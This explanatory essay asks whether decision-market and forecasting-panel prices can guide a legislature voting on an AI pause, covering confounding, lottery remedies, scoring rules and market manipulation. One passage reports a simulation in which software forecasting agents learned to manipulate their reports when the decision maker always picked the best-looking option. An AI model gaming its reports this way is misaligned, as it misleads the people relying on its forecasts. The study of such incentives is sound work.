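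Dynomight then replaces the laser with a market, so that the bet counts only if the contract's closing price is above 50 cents. If other traders know something about the coin, a high closing price is evidence that the coin is good, so the bettor should still offer more than 40 cents. This holds even though the closing price alone determines whether the coin is flipped.

This might not matter if the best option still had the highest price, but Dynomight gives an example where it does not. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. When the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before then, they will pay far more than 60 cents for a bet on it, because they collect $1 if it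 always lands heads and get their money back if it always lands tails, since its price then collapses.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this market and revealed whether B was the heads coin 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, B's price soon rose to 90 per cent. The eventual choice between the coins was still sound, because flipping B if it is the heads coin, and A otherwise, gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, which is better than committing to either coin in advance. But it would be a mistake to read B's early price as its chance of landing heads, or to act on that price before the reveal.

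Dynomight also described a case in which the organiser may do that. Every day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the markets close immediately and an equal chance that someone reveals the truth about B, so the decision comes first half the time. If B stays ahead of A until the reveal, bets on B count in 79.5 per cent of cases (the 50 per cent in which the decision comes first, plus the 29.5 per cent in which the reveal comes first and is good news). They pay out in 59 per cent of all cases. B should therefore trade at about 74 cents (59 divided by 79.5), against 60 for A, and the organiser flips the worse coin whenever the decision comes first. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but B would still have the higher price if its chance of heads were 45 per cent.

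Dynomight offers a proof that a different payout rule would not fix this, because no rule makes traders always bid what they believe if they get their money back when the price closes below a threshold. Two bettors might both think there is a 50 per cent chance that their bets will count, and a 60 per cent chance of heads if they do, but disagree about the coin if the bets do not count. One puts heads at 20 per cent in that case, or 40 per cent overall, and the other at 50 per cent, or 55 per cent overall. Every contract with this refund is worth the same to both of them, because their winnings never depend on that case. The fundamental problem of causal inference applies here too. Nobody flips the coin when the exchange cancels the bets, so no contract can reward a trader for knowing how it would have landed.

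Another problem with decision markets is that traders do not always have an incentive to report honestly when the decision maker simply picks the option with the best price, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by getting a worse option chosen.

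Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 80 per cent with a pause and 75 per cent without one. Contracts that pay $1 for a safe outcome cost 80 cents if they are tied to a pause and 50 cents if they are tied to no pause. A trader who buys no-pause contracts until their price reaches 75 cents earns nothing, because the pause contracts still cost more, so the pause is chosen and the exchange refunds the no-pause bets. But if the trader also sells pause contracts until their price falls below 75 cents, the pause is rejected. The exchange then cancels those sales, and the trader keeps no-pause contracts that are worth 75 cents and cost as little as 50. The strategy fails if other traders push the pause price back up in time.

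### Hanson's reply

Hanson calls the gap between conditional and causal estimates decision selection bias, and he discussed it long before Dynomight did. Slides from *Conditional Markets*, one of his early talks, list it as a potential problem with decision markets. In his Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the gap appears only when the decision and the prices are based on different information.

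His example there is a company whose board may dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth in each case, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Traders therefore price each option by averaging over the cases in which the board would choose it. Dismissal is better on average, but the price is higher for keeping the chief executive. Hanson deliberately built a case in which the prices mislead, and after trying other correlations between the two share values he concluded that the problem is rare. But his board always picks the option with the higher share value. If a legislature instead acts mainly after bad news, the bias can easily make the worse option look better, as the incident example shows.

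Hanson sets out his premises in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, also on Overcoming Bias. He assumes that traders know at least as much as the decision maker, and that both use the same concept of probability when they choose. Traders then learn nothing new from the decision, so they value each contract by what they think the option would cause. Hanson accepts that prices may be biased if the decision maker knows more than the traders. He also expects traders who use the wrong concept of probability to lose money to those who use the right one, but that helps only if traders know at least as much as the decision maker. In the incident example, traders who price the pause by its causal effect lose money.

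If everyone learns about the incident before the vote and can still trade, the example supports Hanson. After an incident, the price is 20 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one. If there is no incident, the prices are 3 and 5 cents. Both pairs correctly show that the pause would help. Traders have in effect adjusted for the confounder, because the two prices in each pair now refer to the same situation.

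In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both of Dynomight's two-coin markets produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He thinks decision makers can avoid this, for instance by letting insiders trade and announcing clearly when they will decide. He and Dynomight disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Dynomight wants supporters of futarchy to state the assumptions under which prices would reflect causal effects, whereas Hanson regards the bias as a known problem with workable solutions.

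The Manifold newsletter's view is closer to Hanson's. It objects that the coin market relied on artificial conditions, including exactly known odds and a scheduled reveal before the close. But the problem does not require exactly known odds, and news often arrives while a bill is pending. The newsletter also describes a game of rock paper scissors in which Manifold users played whichever move had the highest price. Their opponent locked in each move before trading began, so the game did not test the case where news arrives after pricing but before the decision. The users won 4–3, which could easily have been luck.

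### Do real decisions contain enough chance?

Another defence of futarchy is that real institutions already behave somewhat randomly. Governments sometimes ignore the market or act on a whim, and traders who allow for this will partly price in the decision's own effect, but how far they do so depends heavily on the amount of randomness. If legislators in the incident example decided 5 per cent of their votes by tossing a coin, the conditional forecasts would move only from 14.3 and 6.3 per cent to 13.5 and 6.4 per cent. The pause would look harmful until they decided about 62 per cent of votes that way.

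The defence therefore works only if the decision depends mostly on chance, or if the contracts count only when the decision is made at random. Legislators behave unpredictably, but their votes aren't necessarily random. If unexpected votes result from private warnings about AI, they are part of the confounding.

### Can traders create the gap themselves?

Some critics think that decision selection bias would remain even if prices alone determined policy and no outside event interfered. Suppose traders believe that market prices would lead to a pause only when AI development was going badly. A trader with private bad news then has a reason to concentrate on the pause market, since bets on the policy that isn't chosen earn nothing. The trader's bets on a catastrophe there raise the apparent risk of a pause for reasons unrelated to its effects. In the same way, a wasteful policy could look good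 because traders associated it with good times.

This can happen only if traders have different private information, closing prices fail to reveal all of it, and traders share a belief about what approval would signal. If closing prices revealed everything traders knew, approval would tell them nothing more. The critics' algebra assumes a correlation between approval and good times and shows how much damage it would do, but it does not show that trading would produce that correlation.

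Defenders can also point out that a trader whose own bid puts an option in the lead cannot treat that lead as evidence of what others know. Someone certain to place the last bid has no reason to exaggerate. But earlier traders may still exaggerate, and traders have little reason to correct the price of an option that is clearly going to lose. Even if the market picked the right option, the gap between the two prices might not measure how much better that option was, which legislators would need to know if a pause had large drawbacks.

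### A legislature that only consults the market

Hanson's defence is weakest when a legislature looks at the prices and then votes as it likes. The defence requires traders to know whatever sways the vote, but legislators hear things that the public does not. If the incident in the example were classified, prices would stay at 14.3 and 6.3 cents until the vote. A committee member who had read the briefing would need to compare 20 per cent with 30, but could not get either number from the market.

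Trading early also causes a problem, because incidents happen and legislators amend the text in the months before the final vote. If legislators would fill in the blanks in SB 27 with stricter numbers after an incident, the price of contracts that count if the bill passes would mostly reflect strict limits in dangerous worlds, while the price of contracts that count if it fails would reflect no limits in calmer worlds. Trading just before the final vote would remove the problems caused by amendments and public news, but not those caused by what legislators had learned in private.

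The bias could get worse if legislators give weight to the market prices but don't always follow them. Suppose the incident is classified and the apparently alarming prices make legislators more reluctant to pass a pause, so that one passes with probability 0.6 after an incident and only 0.01 otherwise. Passing a pause is now even stronger evidence that there has been an incident. Accurate prices move to 18.9 cents with a pause and 7.3 without, so the pause looks more harmful than before, although it would reduce the risk by just as much as before.

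## How can a legislature arrange its decision so that forecasts are causal?

The forecasts in the incident example mislead because an incident raises both the risk of catastrophe and the chance that a pause passes. A legislature can break that link by making some of its decisions at random. It can also change what it tells forecasters and what it asks them. Most of these remedies have drawbacks that are easier to accept for a small reporting rule than for a national pause.

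### Cancelling some laws by lottery

In his Overcoming Bias post on decision selection bias, Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. He prefers this to adopting proposals at random, because dropping a planned change usually does much less harm than making an unwanted one.

Suppose Congress used this rule for a pause. Whenever a pause passes, an official draws a number from 1 to 20, and a 20 cancels the law. In the 10,000 worlds of the incident example, the pause passes in 2,400, and the draw cancels it in 120 of those. An incident has happened in 80 of the 120, the same two-thirds share as in all the worlds where the pause passed. Of these 80 worlds, 24 end in catastrophe, as do 2 of the other 40, so the risk of catastrophe after a cancellation is 21.7 per cent. Where the pause goes ahead, it is 14.3 per cent. The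 difference (7.3 points, using unrounded figures) is an effect of the pause, because only the draw determined which of the 2,400 worlds kept it.

One reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on a random decision. The example shows that the contracts do have to depend on the result of the draw. A contract that counts whenever there is no pause covers the 7,600 worlds where Congress voted the pause down as well as the 120 where the draw cancelled it. Its accurate price is 6.6 cents, close to the 6.3 cents without any lottery, so the pause still looks harmful. Traders need a separate contract that counts only if the pause passes and the draw then cancels it.

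The effect of 7.3 points is about twice the average effect of 3.6 points (10.0 minus 6.4). In the example, a pause lowers the risk by 10 points after an incident and by 2 points otherwise. Incidents have happened in two thirds of the worlds where a pause passes, but in only a fifth of all worlds. The lottery therefore measures the average effect in situations where a pause would pass, known as the effect of treatment on the treated. A legislator who used it to argue for a pause in a year without an incident would overstate the benefit by more than 5 points.

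To get the average effect, the legislature must sometimes impose a pause it would have voted down. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a way to do this with a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker can do anything, including follow the market. On a 20, the bets count and the decision maker follows a coin toss. Incidents are then equally common with and without a pause, so accurate prices are 6.4 and 10.0 cents. But Congress would have to accept a 1-in-40 chance of a pause it did not want.

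Cancelling a good law also does harm. If a pause after an incident lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a 1-in-20 chance of cancelling it adds half a point to that risk. A smaller chance would do less harm, and *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests deciding at random only 0.1 per cent of the time and making the stakes 1,000 times larger. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it indicates as well as by what it causes.) Someone willing to spend $10,000 on attracting traders would instead offer $10 million and get it back 99.9 per cent of the time.

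Commenters on that post objected that this ties up a lot of money. At 5 per cent interest, setting aside $10 million for a year costs $500,000, which is 50 times the intended subsidy. According to the post, an insurer could instead cover the rare payout for slightly more than $10,000. Another suggestion is to run 1,000 markets on different decisions and cancel all but one at random, so that traders can use the same money in every market. That might suit a large agency that makes thousands of decisions, but Congress doesn't have 1,000 comparable pauses to vote on.

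A legislature might also use chance that arises without a lottery. Dynomight describes Hanson's idea for elections, a market that counts only if the vote is very close, since the winner is then nearly random. For a pause, the contracts could count only if the bill passed or failed by one or two votes. But a few hundred legislators who bargain and count votes beforehand leave less to chance than millions of voters do. A narrow result can also change the pause's effects, because developers may delay complying with a pause that passed by one vote if they expect the next Congress to repeal it.

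### Decision scoring rules

Randomness in the decision also encourages experts to report honestly. Othman and Sandholm showed that experts who know a decision depends on their forecasts can sometimes earn more by misreporting. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements in accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment.

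If the expert is honest, the company invests in wind. It never learns how solar would have done, and it pays the expert nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. But if the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment. The expert can then expect a payment of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and loses nothing for lying about wind.

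Now suppose the company picks the better-looking option 95 per cent of the time and the other option 5 per cent of the time, and divides each payment by the chance of the option it picked. The payment for correcting the forecast for the 5 per cent option is then multiplied by 20. Since the company picks that option one time in 20, the correction earns as much on average as if the company were certain to pick it. Lying about wind can now lose money too, because the company might pick wind.

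| How the company decides | Expert's expected payment if honest | Expected payment for claiming that wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better-looking option | 0 | 0.22 |
| Picks it 95% of the time, and divides payments by the chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

A formula of this kind is called a decision scoring rule. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the most profitable policy for each forecast only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so no formula can lead both to report what they believe. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions they don't expect the assistant to grade, unless the assistant might grade any question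 and gives the unlikely ones more weight.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* applies the same idea to trading. A contract on an option with a 5 per cent chance of being picked pays $20 instead of $1 if the decision maker picks it and the predicted outcome occurs. Traders get no refund if the decision maker picks a different option.

Dividing by the chance can also remove the confounding. Suppose legislators learn from a classified briefing whether an incident has occurred, then decide by a real lottery that gives a pause an 80 per cent chance if it has and a 10 per cent chance if it hasn't. A pause contract counts 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8) after an incident and 10 times otherwise. The 1,600 worlds with both an incident and a pause count as 2,000, and the 800 with a pause but no incident count as 8,000. These match the numbers of worlds with and without an incident among all 10,000,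 so the accurate price is 6.4 cents. The same calculation gives 10.0 cents without a pause. Traders don't need to know about the incident, and legislators can use everything they know when they set the odds. But they have to hold the lottery, because a 60–40 vote doesn't mean that a pause had a 60 per cent chance of passing.

Legislators could make the chance of choosing the worse-looking option as small as they liked, but the smaller the chance, the more the market's funder might have to pay. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) shows that the funder's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

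One way to avoid the lottery is to offer a single expert a share of the benefits and ask only for a recommendation. According to the 2014 paper, the decision maker can then always take the best option, but the paper does not show how several experts could share the reward. Legislators also wouldn't learn how much worse the rejected option was, which they would need to know if a pause had large costs.

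*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more experts compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, and choosing the option with the best forecast from any of them. In the energy example, if one expert gave wind a falsely low forecast, a rival's honest forecast would still lead the company to choose wind, and the dishonest expert would lose money to the rival. However, *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that this result assumes the experts have the same beliefs. Experts on AI risk disagree widely. Even if they agreed, they would gain nothing by being accurate about the rejected option.

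The evidence that such rules work comes mainly from theory and simulations. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) had software agents forecast the contents of two urns for a decision maker, who then picked one. When the decision maker chose partly at random, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always picked the urn with the better forecast, they manipulated their reports, although the decisions were often surprisingly good. The agents learned by trial and error over many rounds, which forecasters of a pause could not do.

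### Letting the market decide on a fixed date

Hanson's other remedies are meant to ensure that the decision is based only on information that the prices reflect. The market could make the decision, or people with inside knowledge could trade in it. He would also announce the moment of decision, measure prices over a short period, and pay more for information just before that period so that news comes out early. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would open a new market before each possible date, with waiting as a third option. Congress could then compare adopting a pause now, rejecting it, and voting again in three months.

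For a pause, the legislature could most simply publish the briefing about the incident a week before the vote. Prices would then move to 20 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one. If the briefing has to stay secret, letting committee members trade would be a poor substitute, because their buying would raise the price of the pause contract from about 14 cents towards 20, and other traders could work out that something had happened.

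If prices decide the outcome, people also have more reason to distort them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to do so in organisations that adopt proposals when markets predict a rise in the price of their digital token. In one example, a proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. There is a 20 per cent chance that the exchange will join. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if it does and $100,000 if it doesn't, so the organisation would lose $280,000 on average. But the proposal is more likely to pass if the exchange joins while trading is open, so traders price it mainly on the assumption that the exchange will join.

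In another example, a supplier asks for a grant worth far less than it costs, and threatens to withdraw its services if the organisation refuses. The threat lowers the forecast for refusal, so the organisation approves the grant. An AI developer could do the same by announcing that it would move its research abroad if a pause passed. If traders believed the threat, the forecast would correctly show a worse outcome under a pause, and a legislature bound by the forecast would reject the pause. The article concludes that such systems need both a lottery and trusted reviewers who reject vague proposals and threats. Relying on reviewers brings back some of the human judgement that futarchy was supposed to replace.

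Traders with a stake in the decision can also manipulate a market that legislators only consult. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $1 billion. The developer could buy catastrophe contracts in the pause market until their price reaches 30 cents, even though they are worth 14. If Congress rejects the pause because of the higher price, the exchange refunds the bets and the developer loses nothing. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* identifies this as a general weakness of markets that void bets on rejected options. If the pause passes anyway, the developer expects to lose about 16 cents per contract, which might be a small price for a chance to save $1 billion.

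Decision makers could try to pay experts who have a stake in the decision enough to make honesty worthwhile. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely, and a forecaster whose relative owns the hall. The mayor can design a payment that, added to whatever the forecaster gains from a booking at the hall, makes an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice. This works fully only if the mayor knows how large that gain is. If the mayor knows it only roughly, the payment can limit how much the forecaster misreports but can't guarantee honesty.

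Frontier developers' interests in a pause are much larger and harder to observe. The mayor's problem is also easier because moving the ceremony doesn't affect the weather, whereas a pause is supposed to change the risk. Anyone can therefore check the weather forecast whatever the mayor decides.

### Forecasting each situation separately

Legislators can avoid a lottery if they can name the confounder. They ask for forecasts with and without a pause in each situation, and for the chance of each situation. In the example, the forecasts are 20 and 30 per cent if there has been an incident, and 3 and 5 per cent if there has not. The chance of an incident is 20 per cent, so the averages are:

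- with a pause: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4 per cent
- without a pause: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.0 per cent

These are the causal forecasts. The weights are shares of all worlds, not just of those where a pause passes, as in any adjustment for a confounder.

The method fails if it misses a confounder. Suppose half of all incidents are severe and half are mild, and only legislators know which kind has happened:

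| Incident | Chance that a pause passes | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 95% | 30% | 45% |
| Mild | 65% | 10% | 15% |

The average risk after an incident is still 20 per cent with a pause and 30 per cent without one. But if forecasters know only that there has been an incident, they take a pause as a sign that it was severe. Their accurate forecasts after an incident are then 21.9 per cent with a pause and 18.8 per cent without one. Averaging these with the forecasts for worlds without an incident gives 6.8 per cent with a pause and 7.8 per cent without one, so the pause appears to lower the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 3.6.

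Dynomight dislikes this approach for the same reasons that make adjustment difficult in observational studies. The answer also depends on how people define the situations, and covering many possible confounders takes many forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables create 1,024 situations, each needing one forecast with a pause and one without, for a total of 2,048 questions about one bill, which is more than any human panel would answer.

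An AI forecaster could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that at least one company does this. Nobody has yet studied how well it works. The article also reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year before it appeared, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

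Testing causal forecasts is difficult because the real world can't be rerun. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times. These tests can show whether an AI distinguishes what a choice causes from what it is only evidence of, but not whether the AI would think of every confounder in a vote on a pause, such as a private warning to a committee chair.

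### Forecasting something observable

A legislature could pay forecasters for predicting a proxy, something observable that is correlated with the outcome, instead of paying them according to whether a catastrophe happens. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose this method in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. In their example, a company choosing between two products has its own imperfect evidence about them. It keeps this evidence secret, asks experts to predict it, and pays them according to how close their predictions are. The experts' pay doesn't depend on which product the company launches, so the company can always choose the better one.

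In the simulations, the evidence is favourable two thirds of the time for a product that will succeed and one third of the time for a product that will fail. If experts give a 60 per cent chance that the evidence is favourable, their forecast implies an 80 per cent chance of success, because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. If the evidence were right 90 per cent of the time, the same forecast would imply only a 62.5 per cent chance. The company therefore needs to know how reliable its evidence is, or to learn this from many earlier decisions. Among products that will succeed, and likewise among those that will fail, the evidence must also be independent of what the experts have seen, and nobody may leak it.

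A government could commission a confidential test of whether current safety methods still work on a much more capable model. It could ask experts to predict the result before it opened the report, and pay them within months whether or not a pause passed. But nobody knows how much a failed test should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe, either with a pause or without one. Legislators would learn what experts expected from the test, but they would need some other way to infer the effect of a pause from those forecasts.

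Some proxies depend on the decision, such as the date when AI reaches a capability milestone or the share of compute that developers use for research. Forecasts of these proxies are useful because legislators can check them sooner, but they do not remove confounding. If Congress tends to pass a pause when AI is advancing quickly, milestones may arrive early in worlds with a pause even if the pause delays them.

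### What could work for a pause

Lotteries suit small rules that a government adopts often. Dynomight imagines a funder with 100 proposals for expensive experiments. The funder opens a market on the result of each one, pays for a random five, refunds the bets on the rest, and uses the forecasts to decide which others to fund. A state could do something similar with 100 minor AI rules, such as deadlines for reporting incidents or the time between audits. It would settle five at random and decide the others after seeing the forecasts. Within a year or two, officials could check the forecasts for the five against what happened, and a bad draw would do little damage. (Once a rule is in force, they could also randomise which companies it covers first.)

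A legislature that decided on a national pause by lottery would make only one draw. Forecasters would still have a reason to be accurate, because they wouldn't know the result beforehand. But we would observe only one potential outcome, either with the pause or without it, so nobody could check afterwards whether the forecasters had estimated the effect correctly.

Legislators would also find it hard to defend the lottery. Governments choose jurors by lottery, but that spreads a burden among citizens, whereas this lottery could deprive everyone of a protection that a majority had just voted for. Chen and colleagues themselves call a commitment "possibly noncredible" if it risks choosing options known to be bad. If traders expect Congress to pass the pause again a week after the draw cancels it, the price for a cancelled pause will reflect a week's delay instead of the status quo path. Even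 Dynomight, who recommends occasional randomisation, hopes that NATO would not use it to decide whether to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine.

Long horizons are a problem for any market on catastrophe, with or without a lottery. At 5 per cent interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. A buyer who puts the risk at 10 per cent would therefore pay at most 6 cents for a contract that pays $1 after a catastrophe. A seller has to keep enough money on deposit for ten years to cover the payout, so even one who was certain of safety would want at least 39 cents. Nobody would trade, so legislators would have no price to read. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on deposits. Very long-running markets may also be relatively easy to manipulate, according to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Its field experiment on 817 markets excluded them because they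 are less representative of markets on other platforms.

Interest on deposits does not help if a catastrophe makes money worthless. Buyers would then pay almost nothing for the contract, with or without a pause, however high they thought the risk was. Markets can instead cover smaller disasters, such as incidents above SB 53's threshold for mass casualties or very large losses. But a pause might affect the chance of such incidents quite differently from the chance of losing control of AI.

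Economists have also designed markets that settle without anyone observing the outcome, as in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). According to *Carroll Mechanisms*, traders in such markets have reason to be truthful only if they have a common prior, meaning they started with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen since. This assumption does not fit the people who argue about AI risk well.

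For a vote on a national pause, a panel would be more realistic than a market. Congress would fix the text and the date of the vote, release as much of the classified evidence as it safely could, and ask forecasters with no financial stake to estimate the risk in each of a few situations, with and without the pause. Some legislators could arrange for the panel to be briefed in secret on the remaining evidence. The panel should list what else might influence the vote, since an omitted confounder will bias the estimates. Congress could score the panel's forecasts of near-term outcomes under the option it chose, but nobody could ever score the forecasts for the other option.

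## What have forecasters said about AI policies, and how far can they be trusted?

Several panels have answered questions of this kind. The Swift Centre's forecasters estimated how much delay to expect from pacing. Other panels have forecast how the risk of harm would vary with safeguards, the speed of AI progress, or hardware controls. Nearly all the questions were conditional, so a legislator has to work out how much each answer reflects a policy's effect.

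### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released the largest survey of experts on how language models might help people make biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists chosen for their strong results in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions.

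| What the experts assumed | Median forecast of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, frontier models stay proprietary, their developers protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza capability adds.

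The question was conditional, but it was fairly close to a causal one because both forecasts assume the same AI capability, so capability can't confound the comparison. The remaining problem is that the reasons for adopting the safeguards may also affect the risk. Governments might require screening after a near miss, when the danger is unusually high, or because they are good at biosecurity in general. An expert who considered these reasons would give a different answer from one who imagined adding the safeguards and changing nothing else.

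A legislator may infer that these experts expected the package to remove most of the added risk if major economies adopted it together. A screening law in one state might reduce the risk much less, since buyers could order from elsewhere.

Treating the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent as the effect of the virology capability is less justified, because a model that passes the test is probably good at other dangerous tasks too. If a law removed virology from the training data, models might fail the test but keep those other abilities, and the risk might fall by much less than 1.2 percentage points.

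The study also shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who held both median views could have given at most a 20 per cent chance of AI matching the virologists by early 2026, because a 20 per cent chance of a 1.5 per cent risk already accounts for the whole 0.3 per cent baseline. By the experts' own estimates, a legislator who used the baseline would have understated the risk about fivefold.

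### Forecasts for faster and slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts by AI models instead of people. Each week four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with short explanations, and the institute publishes the median. The main question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median at the September launch was 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030 and 6 per cent by the end of 2050.

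The models also forecast the best score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. They then forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 on the assumption that this score lands at the 75th percentile of their own forecast, which means faster progress than their median forecast. The assumption raised the forecast risk from 0.47 to roughly 0.67 per cent, a factor of 1.42.

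The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its panel of human experts in May and June 2026, with a much larger contrast between scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent in the slow scenario and 5 per cent in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

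Both exercises are conditional on the speed of AI progress, which no legislature directly chooses. The difference between their forecasts of 5 and 1, 4 points, is probably too high an estimate of how much a 12-month pause would lower the risk. Progress might be slow because AI turned out to be hard to improve, in which case it would probably stay slow after 2030. A pause would slow progress even though AI was not hard to improve, so development would speed up again when the pause ended. The AIRO white paper adds preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, but these may also depend on why forecasters think a government would have adopted the policy.

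The human panel also forecast regulation, which is part of the status quo path. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models and the forecast covered only initial releases, not government restrictions on AI in general.

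### Controls on hardware

The oldest of these exercises is AI Pathways, a two-day workshop in 2023. The forecasting platform Metaculus held it with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part, but on average only five or six answered each question.

Workshop participants forecast the probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, with and without hardware policies. A developer counted if it had trained a model with computing power within a factor of ten of that used for the first transformative AI. The median forecasts were 51 and 68 per cent. The lower one is presumably for a world with the policies, since tighter control of chips should leave fewer developers able to compete.

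A legislator can infer very little from the 17-point difference. With five or six forecasters, one person changing their mind can move the median, and Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". The number of developers is also a poor proxy for risk, since having fewer might weaken the race between them but concentrate power. The forecasts were also conditional, so the difference may partly reflect governments controlling chips more strictly when many developers are already racing.

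Other questions in the workshop were about the odds of a policy response, such as limits on compute, with and without a warning shot (a smaller disaster that alerts governments). According to Metaculus, this was one of the main types. The answers are estimates of how strongly a disaster would influence a policy's adoption, not of what the policy would achieve. An analyst needs such estimates to correct for confounding.

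In the workshop's scenario of a lasting pause, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the United States then leads the world towards a treaty that bans the largest training runs. China is at least five years behind. If forecasters imagine a world like this when asked about the risk given a pause, their answers will be of little use to a legislator voting when there has been no recent attack and the nearest rival is closer behind.

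### How well have people predicted AI progress?

To estimate the effect of a pause, forecasters must predict what AI would do without one. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of such predictions and found that most were too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still predicted too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

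Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5 per cent chance that summer of solving one within the year.

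Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Other forecasts have overestimated progress. Todd reports that AI has advanced 70 to 90 per cent as fast as predicted in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.

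Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. A forecaster could therefore predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about how soon AI will automate research.

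Politics matters as much as technology for a pause, and forecasters have a worse record on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026 and finds that the technical ones held up while most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Whether China would join a pause and whether Congress would end one early are political and geopolitical questions.

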